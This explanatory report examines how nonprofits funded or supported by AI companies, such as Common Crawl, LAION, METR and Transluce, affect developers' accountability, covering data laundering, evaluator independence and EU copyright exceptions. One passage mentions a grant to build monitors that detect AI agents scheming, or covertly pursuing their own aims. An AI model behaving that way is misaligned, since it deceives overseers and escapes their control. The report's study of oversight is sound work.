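# Nonprofits funded by AI companies and their effect on accountability

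## What an arm's-length nonprofit is and how it depends on AI companies

An arm's-length nonprofit is a legally separate organisation whose work an AI company uses and whose resources come partly from AI companies, their staff or their investors. These nonprofits gather the text and images from which AI models learn, test finished models, and study how models might cause harm. Developers, the companies that build and sell large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of this work themselves but also rely on small outside nonprofits. Developers or their employees often give these nonprofits money, computing power or access to company systems.

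Because of this division of labour, a photographer who finds her pictures in a training set, or a government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous, may have to deal with an organisation that is formally separate from the AI company but depends on it. Researchers disagree about whether this makes developers harder or easier to hold to account, and the answer may depend on the terms of each relationship.

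### From web page to tested product

Training a language model requires more text than any team could write or even read. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit with about 18 staff, whose software copies public web pages into an archive that anyone can download for free. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, it releases a new set of more than two billion pages about once a month, and the whole archive is now more than 10 petabytes (ten million gigabytes).

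Common Crawl's raw archive contains hate speech, pornography and a great deal of menu text and error messages, so somebody has to filter it before developers train on it. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, the Mozilla researcher Stefan Baack (2024) found that most developers use a filtered version that others have published, such as Google's C4. He reviewed 47 text-generating models from between 2019 and October 2023, and at least 30 (64%) were trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. The true share may be higher, since some developers disclosed nothing about their training data. The count is also three years old. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words and word fragments) used to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the first ChatGPT was developed.

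LAION, a German nonprofit research network, filtered the images. Its unpaid contributors took image links from Common Crawl, along with the short descriptions site owners had written, and used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each description matched its image. They kept English pairs that scored above 0.28. According to the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, the filtering left 5.8 billion pairs out of more than 50 billion images. The dataset contains only links and captions. According to LAION's *Questions, answered* page, the contributors downloaded the images to score them and then discarded them, so anyone training a model has to download them again.

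Once the developer has a dataset, it starts training the model, which is the expensive part. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a sequence. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions, for instance by paying people to rank its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer.

Nonprofits are involved again at the testing stage. Epoch AI, a US research group, builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Transluce are evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. The AI Safety Fund, a pool of company and philanthropic money, pays for some safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) describes a typical project, in which Apollo Research, a safety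 research organisation, received a grant to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability more narrowly than people do in political talk, where it can mean almost anything from openness to good behaviour. Under his definition, which scholars of public administration use widely, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. Consequences range from fines to a damaged reputation. They don't have to follow in each case, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing out information.

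By this definition, transparency alone is therefore not accountability. A developer can publish a long document about its safety tests, and a nonprofit can list every donor, even if nobody in particular has the standing to question either one. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability because it gives a forum, if one exists, information it can use.

Under this definition, AI data collectors and evaluators have different roles. A nonprofit that collects data carries out part of the conduct that somebody may later have to answer for, and a person with a complaint must work out which organisation to pursue. An evaluator works on the side of the forum. Its staff ask questions and publish a judgement, but they cannot fine anyone. Bovens saw the same limit in ombudsmen and audit chambers, which expose mismanagement but usually leave enforcement to parliament, and he still counted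 them as accountability forums. An evaluator likewise relies on a regulator, a court, a customer or the press to act on its report.

The obligation to explain is less certain. Bovens accepts that an actor may impose this obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit, but he excludes cases where the actor is free to give whatever account it likes. A developer that invites an evaluator in, chooses what to show, and can end the visits at will is close to being such a case.

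### What nonprofit status means in law

Many research nonprofits in the United States are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. The Internal Revenue Service's *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations* lists the basic conditions. An organisation must pursue exempt purposes such as charity, science or education. None of its earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals. It may lobby only to a limited extent and may not campaign for or against political candidates.

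The underlying regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), excludes from scientific status any organisation that does research only for its creators, if those creators are not themselves charities. A developer therefore could not found a laboratory that works only for that developer and obtain charitable status for it. Ordinary product testing or inspection does not count as scientific research either. However, a sponsor may take ownership of a study's patents and copyrights if the research aims to benefit the public. Publishing the results is one way to meet that condition, so a company-funded evaluator probably has a legal motive to publish as well as a scientific one.

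An IRS technical guide also says that an organisation loses its exemption if it primarily benefits private interests, even when the beneficiaries are outsiders. In principle, this rule covers a nonprofit that exists mainly to save one developer money. It is much harder to apply to a nonprofit that gives its data to everybody for free, however much a few companies gain from the data. None of these conditions limits the share of a nonprofit's income that can come from one company or bars a company's employees from the board.

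Other nonprofit categories allow even closer ties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations. Its member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to its *Our mission* page. The Forum has also run the AI Safety Fund directly since June 2025, when the outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. So "nonprofit" can describe both a charity that refuses company money and a body that the companies oversee themselves.

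In Germany the common form is the registered association, or *eingetragener Verein* (e.V.). Under section 21 of the Civil Code (*Chapter 1. General provisions*, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation), an association with a non-commercial object becomes a legal person when the local court registers it. If the object is commercial, the regional government must grant legal personality. Tax privileges for charitable work require a separate finding by the tax office, such as the one that Förderverein AIP, a science association in Potsdam, cites on its *Donations and sponsors* page. LAION e.V., whose *Privacy Policy* gives a Hamburg address, is a registered association. Its registration is evidence that its object is not commercial, but doesn't show who pays for its computers or what other people do with its datasets.

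### Five channels of influence

Since legal form settles so little, independence has to come from the terms on which a nonprofit deals with its backers. A funder can affect a nonprofit's work through five channels:

- Money: OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.
- Ownership of the work: OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, which Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* page describes as a private benchmark, and a company that commissions a benchmark can bargain for title to the questions.
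- Access: METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has relied on those companies for access to their models.
- Publication rights: a contract may let a developer strike confidential material from a report before it appears, whereas Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out any funding that gives the funder editorial control.
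- Ties of staff or donors: Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, used LAION's dataset and hired two of its researchers, as Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* recounts.

A nonprofit that doesn't rely on AI companies for money can still depend on them for access to their models. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

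### Gifts, commissions, computing power and employees' donations

Support also differs in what the giver can expect in return. The recipient decides how to spend an unrestricted gift, so the donor's leverage lies mainly in the prospect of another. That leverage depends on the size of the gift relative to the recipient's budget. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2025), wrote that donations from AI companies and other organisations cover a small fraction of its operating needs, and that no donor controls what it collects, publishes or removes. The first claim is plainly right for most of Common Crawl's history. Dallas Card's *Financing Common Crawl* found in tax filings up to 2022 that the foundation of Common Crawl's founder, Gil Elbaz, had given about $4 million, while Microsoft had given $155,000. In 2023, however, Common Crawl had revenue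 of $1,297,813 and expenses of $600,149, according to Cause IQ's *Commoncrawl Foundation* profile. If both $250,000 gifts fell within that filing, they made up about 39% of the year's income and equalled more than four fifths of its spending. The organisation has grown since, and the share may well have shrunk.

When an AI company commissions work from a nonprofit, it pays for a defined product and has a say in what the study is about, even if the nonprofit's staff decide what it concludes. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic since 2024, including model evaluations and an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its clients, and for each project it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. Most of its income comes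 from donors, and the largest is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026. But Epoch AI lists the amounts of its donations and not its fees for commissioned work, so an outsider cannot work out how much of its budget depends on developers.

Computing power can matter more than cash to a group of volunteers. Before founding Stability AI, Emad Mostaque offered to cover LAION's computing costs unconditionally, while hoping to train his own product on the results. Gulf News reports that early on, the team gained access to processors that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque didn't need a contract to direct LAION's work, because LAION was already building the dataset he wanted. Public institutions can also provide computing power. Two of LAION's co-founders work at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and trained models on its publicly funded machine,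 according to *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023), published by Helmholtz, the association of German research centres that includes Jülich.

Personal donations by a developer's employees are harder to classify. The company does not make the gift and may not know of it, but the donor's wealth may consist largely of company shares. In 2025 Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all of it unrestricted, and nothing from the companies themselves. These figures cover only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they leave out former employees who still held shares. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

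A nonprofit can also invest in the AI industry. Epoch AI puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would increase its budget in the futures where its work matters most. Transluce, as an organisation, holds no equity in developers.

The table shows how six of these organizations described themselves and their support in late 2026. It also lists the earlier sponsors named in LAION's datasheet.

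| Body | Task | Legal form | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Builds open datasets, models and tools | German registered association (e.V.) | Earlier sponsorship by Hugging Face and Stability AI; appeals for funds, computing power and storage |
| Common Crawl | Crawls and archives the public web | US 501(c)(3) | Mainly the Elbaz Family Foundation; free hosting by Amazon Web Services |
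| Epoch AI | Studies AI trends and builds benchmarks | US 501(c)(3) | Mainly grants; commissions from developers and others |
| METR | Tests AI agents and assesses developers' safeguards | US nonprofit | Donations, with none from AI companies; free model use and access |
| Transluce | Evaluates AI systems and builds oversight tools | US 501(c)(3) | Includes unrestricted gifts from developers' employees (38% of 2025 revenue) |
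| AI Safety Fund | Makes grants for safety research | Fund under a US 501(c)(6) | Over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies |

A nonprofit that says it takes no funding from AI companies may still receive other support from them. Transluce defines funding as monetary donations or revenue, which excludes computing credits, although it promises to disclose those credits in the research that uses them. METR says that it has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses significant amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of their models. It does not state what the tokens are worth, but the value at market rates could be large because METR runs AI agents on long tasks.

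## Three views of what these nonprofits do to accountability

People disagree about how the same gifts, free tokens and staff ties affect accountability. Some think the nonprofits shield developers from blame. Others think they bring scrutiny that developers would otherwise escape, and provide data and tests that anyone can use. A third group thinks either can happen, depending on who pays, who picks the work, who owns it, who grants access and who decides what to publish.

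### Baio's charge of data laundering

The writer and programmer Andy Baio gave the shielding view its best-known name in September 2022, about a month after the release of Stable Diffusion. The name alludes to money laundering, in which criminals pass money through an honest business so that it looks clean. The argument of Baio (2022), in *AI Data Laundering*, has four premises:

1. A university or nonprofit collects copyrighted or personal material from the web for research.
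2. The law treats non-commercial research more leniently than business, so the collector can copy things that a company might have to license.
3. A company then trains on the collected material, or adopts a model that the researchers have already trained.
4. People who object find the collector's name on the dataset and complain to the collector, which has little money and no product to withdraw.

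Conclusion: the company gets the material and the collector gets the blame.

According to Baio, this outsourcing "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He was more cautious about the legal claim. He thought it unclear whether training on copyrighted material infringes copyright at all, and argued only that infringement is harder to show when researchers did the collecting and training in a non-commercial setting. A developer could therefore win every copyright case and still avoid accountability, if the people whose work it used never found anyone who had to answer them.

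### Make-A-Video and the Shutterstock clips

Stability AI largely funded LAION's computing, which made LAION an obvious target for this argument. Baio's other examples came from universities. The most recent involved Meta, which had just announced Make-A-Video, a model that generates short videos from written descriptions.

In *Make-A-Video*, Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022) describe training their model in stages. It first learned what things look like from 2.3 billion of LAION's English image and caption pairs. The team excluded pairs with sexual images, toxic words or probable watermarks. The model then learned how things move from videos without captions. Most of its video training used WebVid-10M, a dataset of about ten million clips. To train one of the networks that sharpen the picture, the team added ten million clips from HD-VILA-100M, which Microsoft Research Asia had assembled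 from YouTube.

The programmer Simon Willison downloaded the WebVid file and made it searchable. Willison (2022) reported in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos* that all 10,727,582 of its links led to Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs and footage. The clips were the free previews that Shutterstock watermarks. So Meta's team, which had screened watermarked pictures out of the image data, then trained on millions of watermarked videos.

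Researchers at the University of Oxford had built WebVid. Their paper, which covered an earlier version with 2.5 million clips, gave the source only as "the web". It cited the UK's copyright exceptions for non-commercial research and private study as permission. So the first three of Baio's premises hold here: academics collected the clips, they relied on exceptions for non-commercial work, and one of the world's largest companies trained on the result.

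Shutterstock sent a cease-and-desist request to Max Bain, the Oxford researcher who maintained the WebVid dataset. He can no longer share its links or captions, according to his page, m-bain's *WebVid Dataset* (2021), which dates the change to 23 February 2024. He added that academics could still report results on WebVid for non-commercial purposes, and hinted that copies might exist elsewhere. Meta, by contrast, agreed with Shutterstock in January 2023 to use the company's images, videos and music to develop, train and evaluate its models, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Will Use Shutterstock’s Image Library to Train its AI* (2023). Shutterstock announced this as the expansion of a "long-standing relationship".

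The researcher lost his dataset and Meta gained Shutterstock as a supplier, much as Baio would have expected. His conclusion fits less well, because Meta reached an agreement with Shutterstock that may have privately settled any grievance over Make-A-Video. Shutterstock could get such a deal because, unlike an individual photographer, it controls a large library that developers want.

The example also fits the argument imperfectly. Meta had published a research paper and a demonstration, not a product, so the commercial use was at most indirect. The argument doesn't require Meta to have paid for WebVid, so it applies to academic datasets in general, not only to those of arm's-length nonprofits. HD-VILA-100M came from a company's own laboratory. Researchers' habit of sharing data freely, whoever employs them, probably explains part of what Baio attributed to non-commercial status.

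### Flickr photographs and MegaFace

Baio's older example involved people with much less bargaining power than Shutterstock. MegaFace was a face recognition dataset from the University of Washington. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, traced where its pictures came from and who used them. From 2004, the photo-sharing site Flickr encouraged users to post under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture on stated conditions. In 2014 a group that included researchers from Yahoo Labs and Berkeley released 99.2 million Flickr photographs for research. A year later the Washington team used that collection to build MegaFace, which contained about 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people, from 3,311,471 photographs by 48,383 Flickr users.

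Harvey checked the licence on every photograph and found that 69% forbade commercial use. All the licences required users to credit the photographer, and MegaFace credited nobody. Harvey calculates that each commercial use of the dataset would therefore break more than 3.3 million licences if anyone enforced them, though he concedes that "commercial use" of training data is a grey area.

Companies used MegaFace anyway, to train and compare systems. It was a public contest as well as a dataset, and vendors advertised their scores. Harvey's list of companies that benefited includes Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Samsung, SenseTime and Tencent. The New York Times found that companies and government agencies, including the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had downloaded it thousands of times. Harvey also found download requests from Europol, the Turkish police and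 the head of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces.

Samsung, a Google faculty award, and a grant from the National Science Foundation and Intel paid for part of the MegaFace project, according to Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*. The article also mentions two children from Illinois whose pictures ended up in the dataset because their mother had opened a Flickr account in 2005 and forgotten about it.

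That mother had no obvious party to complain to, because Flickr had hosted the pictures, Yahoo's researchers had repackaged them, and the university had extracted the faces. By the time the university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, other groups had already made new datasets from it, including one funded by SenseTime, and several of these stayed available. MegaFace is better evidence for the shielding view than WebVid is, because no later deal gave the people in the pictures anything.

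Research on supply chains describes the same problem more generally. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which a company that deploys a model blames its supplier and the supplier blames the way the company used it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a similar problem in modular production, where each participant accepts responsibility only for the component it controls. Because this also happens between ordinary businesses, the shielding view is specific to nonprofits only if nonprofit status makes the problem worse, either through the legal privilege in Baio's second premise or because people are reluctant to blame a charity or university.

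### Borrowed credibility

A related argument concerns reputation. It applies to evaluators more than to data collectors, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The public trusts a safety assessment more when it comes from an outside body than when it comes from the company.
2. The outside body needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the company sets the timing and the confidentiality terms.
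3. An evaluator that embarrasses the company may lose that permission, and its staff may lose friends or future jobs.
4. The evaluator therefore has reason to keep quiet, while the company can still tell people that outsiders tested its model.

Conclusion: the company gains credibility without facing a critic who can constrain it.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* states this view most bluntly. Its author, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reports that insiders at evaluation organisations said they could not criticise AI companies in public without losing access to the companies' models. The author also argues that by testing models one at a time for danger, evaluators accept that a company may proceed until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, when the company ought to show that its model is safe. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*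 (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a narrower criticism of evaluators' funding and staff ties.

Some of the premises are easy to support. The essay quotes METR's chief executive as saying that none of METR's work had yet amounted to meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left its staff without formal authority to alert anyone. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* responded to "some confusion" by explaining that METR had never meant to claim it had audited anything. People had evidently given companies, or METR, more credit than the work justified. But METR corrected them publicly, which an organisation that existed to lend companies its reputation would have little reason to do.

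The fourth premise is harder to establish because the insiders are anonymous and an outsider can't easily observe a criticism that nobody made. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with four developers, provides some direct evidence. In it, METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies. METR stands by the conclusions it did publish.

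The essay makes the same accusations against the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the government. If the accusations are fair, the problem comes from dependence on access and overlapping careers, and a public body would have it too. A reader replying to the essay pointed out that financial regulators hire from Wall Street because expertise is scarce, and argued that critics should look at evaluators' decisions instead of their former housemates.

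### More scrutiny and shared resources

People who think nonprofits improve accountability start from a different comparison. The critics compare today's nonprofits with fully independent ones, or with a ban on dangerous models. Defenders compare them with developers that do all this work privately:

1. Developers would gather data and test their own models whether or not nonprofits existed.
2. When a developer does this work in private, outsiders cannot check it.
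3. A nonprofit that publishes its data lets anyone inspect it, and a skilled outside evaluator can catch mistakes that the developer's staff missed.
4. Legislators can more easily require outside tests if somebody already knows how to run them.

Conclusion: nonprofits add information and expertise on which courts, regulators and journalists can draw, even when companies help to pay for them.

Baio himself helped produce one of the best demonstrations of the third premise. A few weeks before he wrote about laundering, he and Willison built a public search engine for some of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* (Willison, 2022) describes how they put the captions and links for 12,096,835 images into a database that anyone could search for a name. LAION's software had rated these images the most attractive, and they made up about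 0.5% of the 2.3 billion on which Stability AI's model first trained. Willison launched the site on a server that cost $1.87 a month, but he soon had to pay for a bigger one.

The database held 1,043,949 images from Pinterest and 497,244 from the stock agency 123RF. A search for Thomas Kinkade, a painter of glowing cottages, found 9,268 images, the most of any artist searched for. Only 15 captions mentioned Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name people often typed into image generators to get his style. The New York Times and the Washington Post both mentioned the analysis. Nobody could have done the same analysis for OpenAI's rival model, DALL-E 2, because the company had not released its training data.

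The WebVid episode also supports this argument. Singer and colleagues presented their use of "only public datasets" as an advantage because it makes their work easier to reproduce, and contrasted it with two earlier video models whose makers had each collected ten million private text-video pairs. Meta named its sources, which allowed Willison to find the Shutterstock clips the day he read the paper. The makers of the earlier models avoided that kind of embarrassment. A cautious developer might well conclude that naming no datasets is safer, so using open data to scrutinize developers could lead them to disclose less.

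Inspection alone does not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense, which involves questions, judgement and possible consequences. An artist who found her paintings in the browser had better information than before, but she gained no right to an answer from Stability AI. The browser also depended on two volunteers, and Willison's search tool was no longer available by December 2023.

The first premise is plausible for the largest companies, but less so for small companies and police contractors. When MegaFace appeared, Google already had a private collection of more than 200 million photographs of about eight million people, so it hardly needed a university's help to train face recognition. For small companies and police contractors, the free dataset may have made the product possible, and it added to the number of organisations that somebody would have to hold to account.

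#### The developers' own case

Developers make the same argument about evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says outside assessors can help in three ways. They can confirm a company's results by repeating its tests or reviewing whether the tests measure what they should. They can examine the same safety claims with their own methods, including deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biological weapons. The Forum reports that repeating a test often exposes errors in the original or shows that a small change in wording alters the result. It argues that confidence grows when separate groups reach similar conclusions by different methods.

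In September 2026, company leaders went further by calling for outside evaluators to be placed within companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, opens by welcoming these calls and links to posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), published the same month, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while people continued to question the field's methods and independence.

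In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers keep much of the control. They decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the work should go. Assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary", and their work complements internal testing without replacing it. The Forum adds that few organisations can do this work and that nobody has settled how to fund it. The third task, supplying missing expertise, also differs in kind from the other two. An outside biologist who designs a test for a company's internal use is helping the company do its job rather than holding it to account, but a reader of the company's safety report could easily mistake one for the other.

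METR's argument is more about timing. It says dangerous developments could come too fast for anyone to respond after the fact, so the world needs early warnings and independent institutions that can check what developers are doing. METR also notes that it prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measurements of what their models can do, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea.

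Several readers of the ControlAI adviser's essay defended evaluators along these lines. The adviser had objected that evaluations make sense only if a law forbids releasing dangerous models, and that no such law exists. One reader answered that the EU's code of practice for AI already requires external evaluation of systemic risks, and another listed statutes in New York, Texas and California. A third described a chicken-and-egg problem, since lawmakers struggle to write a rule before anyone has worked out the technical details. Voluntary testing could plausibly lead to compulsory testing in this way. It might not if companies used voluntary tests to argue that no law was necessary, and we can't tell from a list of statutes which effect was larger.

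### The terms of the relationship

The third position accepts parts of both arguments and denies that either holds for nonprofits in general:

1. Nonprofit status and company support are each compatible with very different amounts of company control.
2. Control matters when the company can use it to decide what an organisation examines, concludes or publishes, or to end the work.
3. Contracts, policies and laws can take those powers away from the company, at least in part.
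4. Removing one power may leave the others in place, so a rule about money alone is not enough.

Conclusion: the same kind of nonprofit can shield a developer on some terms and expose it on others.

Many people who design or practise evaluation hold this view. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent outside organisations, whether nonprofit or for-profit, audit the leading developers. It gives almost no weight to an auditor's legal form and relies instead on safeguards from financial auditing and similar fields, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and company, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell to the company it audits.

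Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) offer the most systematic version of this view in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They distinguish authority over design (deciding what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, money and model access). They ask whether an evaluator can choose its targets, publish freely and keep operating without the consent of whoever supplies those resources. In twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who designed the work but did not control the infrastructure had partial independence at most.

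Adan and colleagues found a similar split in joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models, so the list of authors does not show who could repeat the test.

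The study rests on a small number of projects and on public documents. It measures whether evaluators could act independently, but not whether dependent evaluators reached softer conclusions, which is what critics of industry funding most want to know. One of its definitions is still useful for assessing the organisations here. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money that the evaluator controls for the funded period, but count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR's free tokens somewhat reduce its independence even though they are not cash. The standard may overstate the independence of grant-funded evaluators, since an evaluator that hopes for a renewal also has a reason to please its funder.

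People who agree that terms matter still disagree about which terms are acceptable. METR, for example, refuses gifts from developers' employees, while Transluce accepts them. Transluce's policy also allows paid evaluations if both it and the developer disclose the payment, though it reports having done none so far. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. It accepts credits for using AI models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is more permissive about payment than METR. It rules out company ownership, other significant business with the company, and any reward that depends on the findings. The Forum also asks developers to bring in several evaluators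 and let them report where they disagree.

Someone has to enforce such terms, and a company that agrees to them voluntarily can usually withdraw. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore recommends that governments require evaluation where the risk justifies it and make companies hand over the necessary information. Evaluators should also be free to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company cannot pass by withholding documents. The paper describes political and ideological conflicts of interest as harder to detect than financial ones. Disclosure and recusal (standing aside from a case) do little about an evaluator who shares the developer's outlook.

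### Where the views make different predictions

These positions differ partly on values, because someone who wants to halt AI development will think little of a well-run test. But most of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could change it. The table lists six factual questions and the answer to expect if each view is right. In the table, a holdout set is a group of test problems whose answers the developer cannot see, and a redaction right lets a developer remove confidential material from a report before publication.

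| Question | If nonprofits shield developers | If nonprofits add scrutiny | If the terms decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is legally liable for collected data? | Claims stop at the collector, and the developer escapes | Public datasets help claimants identify and sue the developer | The answer varies with who copied what, for what purpose, and who controlled the collector |
| Who deals with harmful or unwanted material? | The collector takes the complaints, and trained models stay as they are | Outsiders find the material sooner, and developers respond | Repair happens where someone has both a duty to act and a way to reach later users |
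| Do sponsored studies favour the sponsor? | Yes, in most fields and under most rules | Rarely, if the researchers are competent | Yes where the sponsor controls design or publication, and less where it does not |
| Which questions attract money? | Those that leave the company's business alone | Useful ones that nobody else would fund | Those the funder prefers, unless someone independent makes the choice |
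| Can a company fund a benchmark that tests its own models? | The company gains an advantage, and others learn of it late | Yes, and the results tell outsiders more than a private test would | Yes, if there is early disclosure and a proper holdout set |
| What do evaluators do with unwelcome findings? | They soften them or leave them out | They publish them, and the developer changes something | They publish more when the developer has no broad redaction right and cannot end access at will |

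The view in the last column is the easiest to defend and the hardest to test, because almost any result can be attributed to the contract terms. Testing it requires comparing cases with different terms. People who put their hopes in better contracts would be wrong if studies with strict safeguards favoured their sponsors as much as studies with loose ones, or if evaluators with guaranteed access criticised companies no more often than those without it.

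A single dramatic case is also weaker evidence than it seems. An evaluator that publishes one damaging report may have held back two others, and a collector that loses a lawsuit may have been the only defendant the claimant could find. The critics and the defenders also disagree about what developers would do without these nonprofits, and the evidence on that question is mostly indirect. Google's private face collection suggests that a rich company would have gone ahead without MegaFace, but it doesn't show what the hundreds of smaller users would have done.

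## Does collecting data through a nonprofit change who is legally liable?

A company can still be liable for copyright infringement when a nonprofit collects its training data. People are liable in copyright mainly for the copies they make themselves, and a company that trains on a nonprofit's dataset nearly always makes its own copies. Baio's charge of data laundering assumes that the law treats non-commercial research more leniently than business, which is true in the European Union and partly true in the United States, but that leniency doesn't automatically extend to a company that uses the nonprofit's data.

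### Copying, training and output

A photographer might object when someone downloads her picture to build a dataset, when someone copies it again to train a model, or when the finished model generates an image that reproduces a recognisable part of it. Different people may be responsible for each of these acts, and a defence that covers one may not cover the others.

The Regional Court of Hamburg distinguished compiling a dataset from training a model on it in 2024, in the first German judgment on AI training data. Pesch (2025), a law professor who published a translation and commentary, praises this distinction and divides the process into more steps. LAION copied pictures to check their captions, and developers then copied them again because LAION's dataset holds only links. Pesch also discusses memorisation, in which a model stores an almost complete version of a training image in its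 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She considers a memorised image a copy in the legal sense, so training can leave a copy inside the product even after the developer has deleted its files.

### The two European exceptions

In the EU, anyone who copies a protected work needs permission or a statutory exception. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market created two exceptions for text and data mining, which Article 2 defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

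Article 3, the research exception, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4, the general exception, is open to anyone, including commercial companies, but applies only if the owner has not reserved the right to mine the work, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. Germany put the research exception in section 60d of its Copyright Act and the general exception in section 44b.

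A research organisation can be a university, a research institute or another body that conducts scientific research. It must also pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest its profits in research or act in the public interest, according to the summary of section 60d in IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024). A charity that did no research would not qualify. The Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that the test of non-commercial purpose depends on the research activity, not on how the institution is funded.

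Copyright owners cannot opt out of the research exception in Article 3, as they can under Article 4, and Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict Article 3 unenforceable. According to the directive's preamble, an exception confined to research bodies should do owners minimal harm, so member states should not require compensation. That reasoning looks weaker when the research produces a free list of pictures that any company can use for training. Its defenders can reply that the company's own copying falls under Article 4, where owners can opt out.

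The legislators anticipated that a company might use a research body as a front. Under section 60d, a research organisation loses the privilege if it cooperates with a private company that has both a decisive influence on it and preferential access to its results. The preamble gives the example of a company that is a shareholder or member of the organisation. A company that only pays for a dataset and downloads it on the same day as everyone else does not trigger this exclusion.

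### A photographer sues LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, brought the case that tested these rules. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from Bigstock, a picture agency. LAION's software compared the photograph with its caption and added the caption and image link to LAION-5B. Kneschke asked for an injunction against copying the photograph to create training datasets. Even if he had won, the injunction would not have removed his photograph from any model.

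The Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024, holding that the research exception covered LAION's copying of the photograph. It agreed that LAION had no permission to copy it. It also rejected LAION's argument that the copy was temporary, because LAION had downloaded the file deliberately to analyse it and had programmed the deletion itself.

Kneschke questioned whether collecting links was research, since LAION's statutes mentioned only the promotion of research. According to the judgment, LG Hamburg (2024), LAION replied that it trained its own models and had published a paper on the dataset, which other academic works had cited 1,403 times by April 2024. The court said that research includes preparatory steps towards later knowledge and that LAION had made the dataset available to researchers free of charge, so it did not need to settle whether LAION trained models. It also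 found that free publication showed LAION's purpose was non-commercial, and that commercial use by others did not change this.

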